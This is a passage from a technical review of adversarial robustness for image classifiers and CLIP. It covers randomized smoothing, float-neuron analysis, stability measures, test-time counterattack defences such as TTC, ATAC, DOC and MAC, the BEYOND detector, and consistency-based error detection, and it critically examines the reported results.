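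The noise also hides detail, so accuracy on clean images falls as the noise increases. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.25$ to certify 49% of test images as correctly classified under any perturbation of length up to 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. For length 1.0 they used $\sigma = 0.5$ and certified 37%, with a clean accuracy of 57%. For length 3.0 they needed $\sigma = 1$ and certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%. They trained these networks on noisy images, since an ordinary network can't be expected to classify such noisy copies correctly.

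Certified radii are hard to compare with a budget of 8/255 per value. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255, the perturbation has length 1.74, so the radius of 1.16 in the example doesn't cover it. That radius covers every attack that moves each value by up to about 5/255. For an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, the same radius covers every attack only if the limit is below 1/255 per value.

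The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2023) constructs a case in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 even though an adversarial image lies at distance 0.8. It also proposes a corrected procedure.

### Float neurons

In *On Explaining Neural Network Robustness with Activation Path* (2023), Jiang proposes an explanation of what smoothing changes inside the network, based on which ReLU units switch on or off near an image. Jiang calls a unit a float neuron if it is on for some images in the neighbourhood and off for others, and a fixed neuron if it keeps the same state throughout. Jiang finds that most neurons make a locally stable contribution to the output, while the float neurons, a minority, can change the prediction greatly.

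Jiang (2024), in *Interpretability of Feed Forward Neural Network from Activation Perspective*, gives the full argument. A ReLU network's output is a sum over paths, each of which runs from an input value or a unit's constant through one unit per layer to a class score. A path with at least one float neuron is a float path, and all others are fixed paths. Near an image, the output splits into

$$f(x) = Z_I(x) + Z_T(x),$$

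where $Z_I$ is the sum over fixed paths and $Z_T$ the sum over float paths. All the switches along a fixed path stay as they are, so $Z_I$ is linear in the neighbourhood. Only $Z_T$ can bend.

This differs from the consistency condition. In the five-unit example, unit 4 is a float neuron because it rises from zero to 2.1, but unit 5 counts as fixed because it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 without switching off. A unit that switches between 0 and 0.01 is a float neuron even though its activation barely changes.

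The share of float neurons varies with the network and the layer. For VGG16, a 16-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Jiang estimated the shares from 1,000 slightly noisy copies of each image. With ordinary training, about 70% of the neurons in the first layer were float neurons, so stable neurons were the majority only in deeper layers. Training on noisy images lowered the average share to 10–15%. After PGD training, the share was below 5% in layers deeper than the twelfth.

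The next experiment removed the float neurons from VGG16 networks, with FGSM attacks at 8/255:

| Training | Clean, full network | Clean, fixed paths only | Attacked, full network | Attacked, fixed paths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.05% | 86.95% | 0.00% | 85.08% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 80.47% | 73.55% | 48.59% | 66.84% |

The rise from 0% to 85.08% comes from another oracle experiment, because Jiang identified the float neurons by comparing the attacked image with its clean version. Removing every unit that switched between the two leaves a network that applies the same linear formula to both images, so the answers are likely to agree, and the clean answer is right for most images. Still, removal helped without any retraining, whereas the oracle mask of Ozfatura and colleagues lowered robust accuracy when they applied it only at test time. That mask acted on a single layer, while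 Jiang removed units throughout the network.

The decomposition also explains a limit of smoothing. Random noise is equally likely to push a linear function up or down, so averaging over noise leaves $Z_I$ unchanged and affects only $Z_T$. Jiang concludes that smoothing can repair errors from float paths but can't help where the fixed part is too steep. For the purely linear case, Cohen and colleagues had proved that smoothing a two-class classifier gives back the same classifier. Averaging over noise therefore leaves a unit that outputs a weighted sum of pixel values just as exposed to the worst perturbation.

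### Repressing the float paths

If float paths cause most of the damage, a defender can shrink them before the vote. Jiang calls this a smoothed classifier with repressed float path (SC-RFP). For each noisy copy, the method runs the received image and the copy through the network side by side. In every block of layers, it marks the units that are on for one and off for the other, and multiplies their values in the noisy copy by $1-\eta$, so $\eta = 0.10$ shrinks them by 10%. The resulting prediction counts as one vote.

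The thesis adds a training step that does the opposite. It enlarges the marked values by 1% or 2%, so that errors caused by float neurons raise the loss more and training works harder to reduce them. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the shares of test images certified as correct were:

| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 67.2% | 43.9% | 31.0% | 21.8% | 7.1% |
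| Enlarging by 2% in training only | 67.4% | 43.9% | 33.9% | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Shrinking by 10% at prediction only | 69.6% | 50.0% | 39.8% | 30.7% | 12.9% |

The effect was much smaller on ImageNet. With $\sigma = 0.5$, shrinking by 1% raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37.8% to 38.1%. Shrinking by 10% lowered it to 36.9% and reduced clean accuracy by almost six percentage points.

The certificates in the last row rely on the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, but SC-RFP doesn't meet its requirement of one fixed function $f$ that sees only the noisy copy. In SC-RFP, the treatment of each copy also depends on the received image, because that image determines which units count as float. An attack therefore changes the voting rule as well as the copies. If a rule gave every copy the label of the received image, the vote would always be unanimous and the formula would give a very large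 radius, although an attacker could fool the system as easily as the plain network. Shrinking by 10% is far milder, but it also pulls the copies towards the received image. Jiang justifies reusing the radius formula by arguing that both classifiers draw the same noise, which doesn't address this dependence. The training-only version leaves prediction unchanged, so the standard guarantee applies to it, and its gains are at most about three points.

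### Selection and averaging compared

Masking out activations that change across perturbed copies of an input assumes that they are harmful, or at least not worth keeping, whereas averaging them assumes that the changes are errors around a useful value.

This makes averaging better suited than masking to attacks that remove true evidence. In the altered five-unit example, where class A also depends on unit 5, B still scored higher on the attacked image after masking, because a mask can't restore the activation the attack removed from unit 5. If averaging over copies returns unit 5 to 0.7 and unit 4 to 0.1, A scores 3.5 and B scores 3.23. Kulkarni and Weng found that successful attacks do weaken the units important to the correct class, so this kind of recovery could matter in real networks.

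Averaging reduces false evidence but doesn't remove it. If the attack raises a unit so far that even its average over the copies is too high, removing the unit would work better. Averaging also needs copies that disturb the attack more than the object. Small shifts barely reduced clean accuracy, but they removed only part of the attack's effect, even when the attacker didn't account for them. Strong noise gives a robustness guarantee but hides much of the picture.

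Neither approach helps against false evidence that is the same in every copy, because a mask would keep it and an average would leave it at full strength.

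## Whether attacked images are less stable than clean ones

Masking and averaging work best if the evidence that an attack adds is more fragile than the evidence from the object. Many methods also assume that the classifier is less stable around an attacked image than around a clean one. Some experiments support this assumption and others contradict it, partly because they measure different things.

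### How much noise changes the label

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measure stability by how much random noise it takes to change an image's label. Let $C(x)$ be the label that the network gives to image $x$, right or wrong. The image is $(\gamma,\sigma)$-stable if

$$P\big[C(x') = C(x)\big] \ge \gamma, \qquad x' \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I),$$

so that at least a share $\gamma$ of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ keep its label. The image's $\gamma$-persistence is the largest noise level up to which this holds. Bell and colleagues mostly use $\gamma = 0.7$, so persistence is the noise level at which 30% of the copies change label. They estimate it by classifying random copies and repeatedly halving the range of possible noise levels.

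They trained networks of increasing complexity on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacked them by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Each row of the table averages over 300 clean and 300 attacked images. Attack size is the root-mean-square change per pixel, so it can be compared directly with the noise level.

| Network | Size of attack | Persistence, clean | Persistence, attacked |
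|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strong regularisation | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weak regularisation | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 0.10 | 0.793 | 0.0929 |

In the convolutional networks, attacked images were roughly 5 to 120 times less persistent than clean ones. In the simplest networks the order was reversed, because an attack had to change the image so much that the result was often more persistent than a natural digit.

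On ImageNet, Bell and colleagues attacked photographs of goldfinches, aiming each attack at one of 28 randomly chosen wrong classes. Average persistence fell from 0.0155 to 0.0049 in AlexNet and from 0.0146 to 0.0011 in VGG16, two older networks without adversarial training. The photographs came from only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Low persistence may mean only that the attack stopped soon after the label changed. If the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance $d$, a share $\Phi(d/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies keep the label, and the 0.7-persistence is about $1.9d$. By this estimate, the attacked digits for the widest convolutional network lie about 0.05 beyond the boundary, after a perturbation of length 2.8 (0.10 times the square root of 784 pixels). A clean image equally close to a flat boundary would be no more persistent.

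However, Bell and colleagues have some evidence that the boundary is not flat. They measured persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an attacked version that VGG16 labels as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped just where the label changed. Points at equal distances on either side of a flat boundary would have the same persistence, so the drop suggests that the boundary bends around the attacked image and that noise often moves the image back across it.

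### False stability in CLIP

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports the opposite for small noise. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. One encoder turns an image into a vector, its representation, and another does the same for texts such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP chooses the class whose text representation is closest in direction to the image's, so it can classify images from a new dataset without further training.

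With $f$ for the image encoder, Xing and colleagues define the drift ratio

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|},$$

where each entry of the noise $n$ is uniform between $-\epsilon_{\text{random}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{random}}$. A ratio of 0.2 means that the noise moved the representation by a fifth of its own length. They measured $\tau$ on 100 random images from each of 16 datasets, before and after a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

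With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the representations of attacked images moved less than those of clean images. As the noise grew, $\tau$ rose steadily for clean images but disproportionately for attacked ones. Xing and colleagues call this false stability. They point out that Wu and colleagues found in 2021 that attacked images were more vulnerable to small noise than clean ones. That study used adversarially trained networks.

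### The first-order argument

The supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* offers an explanation based on the encoder's Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the representation changes with each pixel value. It runs as follows:

1. For small noise, $f(x+n) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,n$, so the representation moves by about $\|J(x)\,n\|$.
2. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which depends on $J$. It therefore ends at an image $x'$ where the encoder responds unusually strongly in one direction.
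3. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions and has almost no component along that one.
4. Hence $\|J(x')\,n\| < \|J(x)\,n\|$, and the attacked image moves less.

The fourth step does not follow from the others. Random noise has almost no component along any fixed direction, and this is as true around the clean image as around the attacked one. If the entries of the noise are independent with variance $s^2$, the average squared movement is

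$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\,n\|^2 = s^2 \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}(x)^2.$$

A stronger response in one direction makes this sum larger. If the attack really ended where one response was unusually strong, without changing the others, attacked images would move slightly more than clean ones.

A linear encoder is a simple counterexample. Its Jacobian is the same everywhere, so noise moves the representations of clean and attacked images equally far, even though PGD works as the second step describes. False stability must therefore come from a change in the Jacobian between the two images or in the length of the representation. A change in the Jacobian is an effect of curvature, which the first-order argument leaves out. Length matters because $\tau$ divides by $\|f(x)\|$, so an attack that made the representation longer would lower $\tau$ even if noise moved it just as far. The measurement may well be right,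 but it still needs an explanation. Computing the sum above for clean and attacked images would be a good start.

### Why the results differ

Persistence depends on whether the label changes, while $\tau$ measures only how far the representation moves. Suppose noise typically moves a clean image's representation by 0.2 and the nearest class boundary is 1.0 away. After an attack, the same noise moves it by only 0.1, but the boundary is now 0.05 away. The attacked image has both lower $\tau$ and lower persistence. Both results could therefore hold in a single network, but none of these papers reports both measures for the same network.

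The size of the noise alone can't explain the disagreement. Uniform noise of up to 4/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.009. If Bell and colleagues measured persistence with pixel values from 0 to 1, that is eight times the average persistence of attacked images in VGG16, but less than the average for clean images. Attacked images would then lose their labels in VGG16 at noise levels where their representations in CLIP are unusually steady.

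Within CLIP, though, the size and kind of change matter a great deal. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) measured the same ratio as $\tau$ but used random alterations of the image instead of noise alone. Each copy was rotated by up to 5 degrees, shifted by up to 4% and slightly rescaled, and some copies were also blurred, recoloured or given mild noise. On ImageNet, the average movement was lowest for clean images and rose steadily with the strength of the attack.

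Kim and Um compare the final output of a CLIP image encoder, as do Xing and colleagues, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the reversal. Shifting an image by a few pixels can change many colour values by far more than 4/255, and it moves the fine pattern of the attack relative to the grid on which the attacker computed it. Most plausibly, an attacked representation is stable under slight noise but unstable under larger or more structured changes. This fits both the steep rise of $\tau$ under stronger noise and the gains Lao and colleagues obtained by averaging over small shifts.

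Xing and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's training on attacked images, lowered $\tau$ for clean images by orders of magnitude. A low $\tau$ can therefore come from an attack or from a less sensitive encoder, and a threshold chosen for one network will not suit another.

### Pushing the image away from its representation

Xing and colleagues use false stability as the trigger for a defence, test-time counterattacks (TTC). Like CCA, it perturbs the received image, but it tries to move the representation as far as possible instead of lowering the sum of the activations. It works as follows:

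1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the received image and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that increase $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|$, keeping $\delta$ within 4/255.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%, and classify the result.

The counterattack needs no label or target. It only pushes the image's representation away from its current value, in the hope that, for an attacked image, more of the possible changes would improve the representation than worsen it.

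Xing and colleagues tested it against ten-step PGD, and raised the number of counterattack steps to five for the larger budget. The averages over 16 datasets were:

| Method | Robust, 1/255 | Clean, 1/255 setting | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 4/255 setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 2.70% | 61.51% | 0.09% | 61.51% |
| Random noise up to 4/255 | 3.86% | 61.61% | 0.06% | 61.61% |
| Averaging outputs over nine views | 33.28% | 61.79% | 7.79% | 61.79% |
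| TTC | 39.17% | 59.75% | 20.63% | 55.99% |

At 1/255, TTC beat the method of Pérez and colleagues (third row) by about six points. It also beat the best of three adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which had 28.76% robust accuracy and only 42.30% clean accuracy.

These averages include some odd cases. On PCAM, where the task is to detect whether a tissue image contains a tumour, robust accuracy rose from 0.08% to 52.85%, which is close to guessing with two classes. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, random noise alone raised clean accuracy from 42.59% to 53.24%. Without EuroSAT, the average loss of clean accuracy would be about 2.6 points instead of 1.8.

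### What the threshold reveals

The supplement also varies the threshold on $\tau$ under the 1/255 attack:

| Threshold | Robust, average | Clean, average | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.56% | 61.63% | 2.07% | 2.77% |
| 0.1 | 18.14% | 61.46% | 2.15% | 18.95% |
| 0.15 | 31.84% | 61.00% | 7.62% | 33.06% |
| 0.2 | 39.17% | 59.75% | 28.75% | 38.41% |
| 0.3 | 43.89% | 54.18% | 50.10% | 40.66% |
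| 0.4 | 44.52% | 47.75% | 52.36% | 40.91% |

With a higher threshold, the counterattack is applied to more images, both attacked and clean. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by five points and reduces clean accuracy by 12.

The two right-hand columns show how much $\tau$ depends on the kind of image. With a threshold of 0.1, the defence recovers many attacked ImageNet images but almost none from CIFAR-10. With a threshold of 0.2, it reaches nearly its full effect on ImageNet but only about half on CIFAR-10. Many attacked CIFAR-10 images therefore probably have a $\tau$ above 0.2 and pass as clean.

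Clean images also differ between datasets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 81.18% under both TTC and random noise. The threshold evidently exempted nearly all clean images from the counterattack, and the four-point loss came from the noise in the first step. On ImageNet, noise left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 59.34%, but TTC reduced it to 49.39%. The supplement attributes this to the unusually low $\tau$ of clean ImageNet images, which causes the defence to counterattack many of them unnecessarily. With five steps, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 34.00%.

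So even within one model, "less movement than a clean image" has no fixed meaning. Xing and colleagues chose 0.2 by looking at clean images and suggest adapting it to each kind of data in future.

In all these tests, the attacker has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the counterattack. The supplement formulates an adaptive attack that would maximise the loss on the image after the counterattack, using a single gradient step to approximate the counterattack, but it reports no accuracy under this attack.

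*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tested TTC with two adaptive attacks of a different form. The first searched for images whose representation the counterattack could hardly move, and it reduced TTC's average accuracy on six datasets at 4/255 from 16.46% to 1.28%. The second searched for images that raised the loss and whose representation the counterattack would move a long way, and it reduced the average to 2.78%.

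### Using the direction of movement

Su and Balogh's own defence, augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction (ATAC), uses the direction in which a representation moves when the image is transformed. It makes five copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees either way, and computes the difference between the image's representation and each copy's. It then measures how well the directions of the five differences agree by averaging their cosine similarity to their mean. The directions should be similar if the copies all undo the same attack, and scattered if the image is clean.

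When the agreement exceeds 0.85, ATAC shifts the representation by seven times the mean difference. The formulas as printed would move it away from the copies and strengthen the attack, so the method presumably moves it towards them and far past them.

Against ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.94% robust accuracy over 13 datasets, while undefended CLIP classified 62.57% of the clean images correctly. On a dataset of aircraft types, ATAC scored 50.02% on attacked images and 19.65% on clean ones. Even undoing the attack perfectly could not produce these figures, so the attack must be adding information about the label. The oracle experiment also suggested this.

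Su and Balogh give a convincing explanation. Untargeted PGD pushes the representation away from the correct class, so reversing and exaggerating the push leads towards that class, even for images that CLIP would have got wrong without an attack. They checked this on six datasets by changing the attack:

| Attack | ATAC's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD at 4/255 | 81.36% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
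| PGD that stops when the label changes | 54.13% |
| PGD that only moves the representation, without using a label | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.44% |

A far larger attack was easier to correct, which makes sense only if the attack contains information about the correct class. Stopping early helped the attacker because it left a smaller and less consistent displacement. This makes it awkward to combine this signal with persistence, since an attack that stops just past the boundary should have the lowest persistence. An adaptive attack that took account of the whole defence reduced ATAC's accuracy from 76.67% to 7.21%. That test used six datasets, only two of which were among the six in the table.

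### Better counterattacks and a reversed trigger

In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of TTC but changed its search. Their directional orthogonal counterattack (DOC) adds a random perpendicular direction to each gradient and carries over part of the previous step, to reach more varied representations than the gradient alone would find. Over 16 datasets at 4/255, DOC reached 31.02% robust and 58.26% clean accuracy, compared with 21.22% and 55.63% for TTC.

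DOC also replaces $\tau$ with one minus the average cosine similarity between the image's representation and those of several noisy copies. This score ignores changes in the representation's length. Like TTC, DOC's formula gives the strongest counterattack to images with low scores, meaning those whose representations move little. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that a low score suggests a clean image.

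The experiments support the formula. Adding the score to TTC without changing its search raised clean accuracy from 55.66% to 58.23% and accuracy under PGD from 21.43% to 23.37%. If clean images were more stable than attacked ones, the formula would disturb them most, so the gain in clean accuracy would be hard to explain. This supports false stability, although most of DOC's robustness comes from the new search, which reached 31.83% without the score.

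These results are weaker evidence because the paper reports DOC's average under AutoAttack as 17.1% in one place and 25.89% in another, without explanation, and its main experiments include no adaptive attack. On ImageNet, DOC still lowered clean accuracy by almost 18 points.

Kim and Um's multi-view guided adaptive counterattack (MAC) reverses the trigger, applying the counterattack in full when the random alterations described above move a representation a long way and hardly at all when they move it little. It runs the counterattack on the image and on one altered copy, then averages the two sets of class scores. The counterattack's weight rises smoothly but steeply around a movement threshold of 0.7, from 0.7% at 0.65 to 99.3% at 0.75.

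Under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, MAC averaged 45.2% accuracy on ten datasets, while TTC averaged only 6.8%. MAC's clean accuracy was 58.7%, close to undefended CLIP's 58.9%. The comparison with TTC somewhat favours MAC, whose counterattack may change each colour value by 8/255, twice TTC's limit. But when Kim and Um put noise-based triggers into their own method, MAC, robustness was very low, whether the trigger was a hard switch or a gradual weight. Movement under structured alterations therefore seems a much better sign of strong attacks on CLIP than stillness under noise. An adaptive attack reduced MAC's accuracy to 17.5%.

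### Why random noise misses the worst direction

Persistence and $\tau$ both rely on random samples, and neither measures the effect of the worst nearby perturbation well. The falsely stable images in TTC are stable in nearly all directions but very unstable in a few. Noise of up to 4/255 barely moves their representations and restores the correct label for almost none of the attacked images. Two gradient steps within the same limit move the representations far enough to raise average accuracy from 3.86% to 39.17%.

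Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, a paper that also has the mathematician Desmond Higham among its authors, show why this is normal when images have many pixels. Suppose a flat class boundary lies at distance $\epsilon$ from an image with $n$ colour values, and we draw a perturbation at random from a ball of radius $\delta \ge \epsilon$. They prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

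$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

Let the ball's radius be ten times the distance to the boundary, so that random perturbations can be ten times as long as the shortest successful attack. The bound is then:

| Number of values | Example | Chance per random perturbation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A point on a page | 49.5% |
| 100 | A 10 × 10 greyscale image | 30% |
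| 784 | An MNIST digit | 1% |
| 3,072 | A CIFAR-10 image | 1 in 10 million |
| 150,528 | An ImageNet image | about $10^{-329}$ |

To cross the boundary, a perturbation must move the image by at least $\epsilon$ in one particular direction. For an image with 3,072 values, a random perturbation of length $10\epsilon$ typically moves it only $0.18\epsilon$ in that direction. This is smaller than the perturbation's full length by a factor of 55, the same factor as for a single unit.

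Real networks are less extreme. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, found a small successful attack on about 90% of test images, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 0.17% of these images when the perturbations were up to twice the length of the attack, 2.57% at five times the length, and 40.57% at ten times. On ImageNet, the share at ten times the length was 2.5% for a ResNet-50 and 1.4% for VGG19.

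If the boundary were flat, 2,000 samples at ten times the length would succeed for at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, far below the 40.57% success rate. Real boundaries curve, and random noise may meet them in several places. The gradient attack may also have missed the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary were half as far away as the attack indicated, 2,000 samples would very probably include one that crossed it. The theorem explains the gap between random and worst-case perturbations well, but it can't be used to predict how many samples a real network needs.

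The gap is similar on MNIST. In the widest convolutional network, an attack with a root-mean-square change of 0.10 was enough to change the label, while random noise had to reach 0.793 to change it in 30% of copies.

Random noise can still expose an image that someone has already attacked. Only a few directions lead from a clean image to a nearby attack, but if the attack stopped just past the boundary, many directions lead back. If the boundary were flat, nearly half of all noisy copies would return to the original class once the noise was large compared with the attacked image's distance from the boundary. Going further past the boundary makes this less likely, and an attacker with perturbation budget to spare can choose how far to go.

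Training with random noise is also a poor way to remove the rare directions. When Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, even strong noise left the networks nearly as vulnerable to attack and greatly reduced their accuracy.

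## Using consistency to flag attacks and errors

A classifier doesn't have to answer every time. If consistency can reveal which predictions are unreliable, the system can reject those images or pass them to a person, without anyone having to work out which activations an attack has changed. But the system will also flag some clean images by mistake.

### BEYOND: fifty altered copies and a second network

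He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, built a detector called BEYOND around a second network, which they took from self-supervised learning. This kind of training uses no class labels. It rewards the network for giving similar representations to an image and to altered copies of it. He and colleagues then trained one extra layer to predict classes from the second network's features. For each image that arrives, BEYOND works as follows:

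1. The original classifier labels the image.
2. The detector makes 50 altered copies by flipping, cropping, recolouring and greying the image in different combinations. A fixed random seed keeps the alterations the same every time.
3. The second network labels each copy, and the detector counts how many of these labels match the classifier's label for the image.
4. The second network also computes a representation of the image and of each copy. The detector counts the copies whose representation has a high cosine similarity to the image's.
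5. If either count is below its threshold, the detector rejects the image.

The thresholds come from clean images alone and allow about 5% false alarms. (The printed algorithm counts dissimilar copies in step 4 and rejects images that have few of them, which must be a slip.)

Papers usually report detection results as AUC, also called AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Against PGD with a budget of 0.02, about 5/255, BEYOND reached an AUC of 99.28% on CIFAR-10 and 96.26% on ImageNet. With a budget of 8/255 and a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught only 82.8% of PGD images on CIFAR-10, even though the attacks weren't designed to evade it.

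Some of this success comes from comparing two different networks in step 3 rather than from consistency. The second network may still correctly label an image attacked using the classifier, so the two networks' labels disagree even if the second network gives the image and all its copies the same label. The AUC on CIFAR-10 was 82.03% when the attack also targeted the second network's labels.

### An attack on both of BEYOND's tests

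He et al. argue that an attacker who knows about the defense has two conflicting goals. The perturbation must be strong enough that altered copies of the image also get the wrong label, but weak enough that their representations stay close to the image's. Both goals depend on the same network, so their gradients partly cancel.

An attacker can in principle avoid the conflict, since a genuine photograph of the wrong class passes both tests. The conflict protects the classifier only while the attacker's perturbation budget is too small to produce an image that the second network treats like such a photograph. Consistent with this, the adaptive attack broke BEYOND completely in experiments with budgets above 16/255.

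BEYOND was already weak at smaller budgets. An attack that gave both goals equal weight reduced its AUC to 63.91% on CIFAR-10, but only to 88.49% on CIFAR-100. He and colleagues also report robust accuracy for the whole system, which counts a rejected attack as a success for the defender. Robust accuracy was 19.45% with an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. It was 88.38% at a budget of 0.01 and 13.80% at 8/255 under Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to fool a classifier and a detector together.

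With an adversarially trained classifier, the figure under the adaptive attack rose to 93.20%. This is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, where four adversarially trained classifiers with BEYOND scored only 81% to 84% under AutoAttack, which didn't target the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Either the adaptive attack was weak against these classifiers, or the two tests differ in their settings or in how they count images.

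### Consistency against plain confidence

A classifier's confidence, its highest class probability, already serves as a warning sign and takes little compute. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether checking altered copies of an image adds to that signal. Their Decision Consistency Framework measures the classifier's outputs, not its internal activations. It applies six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, slight Gaussian noise, slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75.

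Label stability $S$ is the share of operators that leave the predicted label unchanged. Confidence deviation $D$ is the average change in the highest class probability. The consistency score combines them:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D).$$

If one of six operators changes the label and the confidence moves by 0.10 on average, $S$ is 0.83 and $C$ is 0.87. The deviation $D$ compares the highest probabilities even when they belong to different classes, so a prediction that jumps from 90% cat to 90% dog adds nothing to it.

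Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations with three random seeds per configuration. In most evaluations, they froze a network's ImageNet weights and trained only a new final layer on the task.

### How far the scores must move to change a label

Kalita and Singh also prove a simple inequality that explains much of what they found. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, the lead of the predicted class $a$ over its strongest rival, measured in class scores (logits). An operator changes the scores by a vector $\Delta$, whose length is the logit displacement. For some class $b$ to overtake $a$, it must gain at least $\gamma$ on it, so

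$$\gamma \;\le\; \Delta_b-\Delta_a \;\le\; |\Delta_a|+|\Delta_b| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2+\Delta_b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The third step holds because two numbers with a fixed sum of squares have the largest sum when they are equal. The last step adds the changes in the other classes' scores, which cannot make the vector shorter.

If the margin is 3 and the displacement is 2, the most harmful change lowers $a$ by 1.41 and raises $b$ by 1.41. This closes 2.83 of the gap and leaves $a$ ahead by 0.17, so the label can't change. If the displacement is 2.2, the change can close up to 3.11, so the label can flip, but it may not. It stays the same if the operator mainly moves the scores of other classes that are far behind.

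A flip therefore depends on the margin and the displacement, and the classifier's ordinary output already contains the margin. Checking copies can only help if the displacement differs between wrong and correct predictions with the same class scores. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and measured how well the displacement separated correct from wrong predictions within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, almost the same as guessing.

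The inequality also gives a guarantee that takes little compute. Kalita and Singh took 1,000 unlabelled images, multiplied each image's largest displacement by $\sqrt{2}$, and set a threshold that about 95% of these values fall below. A new image receives a certificate if its margin is above the threshold, so no altered copies are needed. If new images come from the same source, at most 5% can receive a certificate and still change label under one of the six operators. In 84 runs, this never happened to more than 0.3% of the images. Only 23% of images received a certificate, but the classifier was right on 98.9% of them, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The certificate does not protect against attacks, because they can move the scores much further than the six operators do.

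### Results on clean images

On clean images, confidence separated correct from wrong predictions better than the consistency score did in every group of models (AUROC):

| Models | Runs | Confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
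| Thirteen varied networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency check took 8 to 15 times as long. Label stability alone reached only 0.700, and adding it to a model that already used confidence and margin brought a gain of only 0.001.

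In the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image reached 0.939, better than the 0.920 for a single image. Averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas counting disagreements adds little information beyond the margin.

### Noise and attacks

Consistency does better when something has inflated the classifier's confidence. Kalita and Singh tested the fully trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 19 kinds of damage. The consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise but was about 0.04 worse on blurred images. On noisy images, the blur operator alone reached 0.878, versus 0.753 for the margin. This is presumably because blurring removes some of the noise and exposes predictions that depended on it.

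To use this advantage, a defender has to know what kind of corruption to expect. Adding the consistency measures to a model based on confidence raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the model learned from labelled examples of the same corruption, but by only 0.009 when it learned from clean images alone.

Attacks inflate confidence even more. Before the experiment, Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would detect attacked images better than confidence. They attacked the same 14 networks, none of them adversarially trained, with ten-step PGD and measured how well each score separated clean from attacked images:

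| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six operators | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise operator only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of the penultimate activations | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The prediction was right, but the comparison overstates consistency's advantage at larger budgets. An AUROC of 0.023 means attacked images almost always had higher confidence than clean ones. A detector that flagged unusually high confidence would therefore score 0.977 at 8/255, higher than any score in the table. At 2/255 it would score only 0.63, so consistency does have an advantage there.

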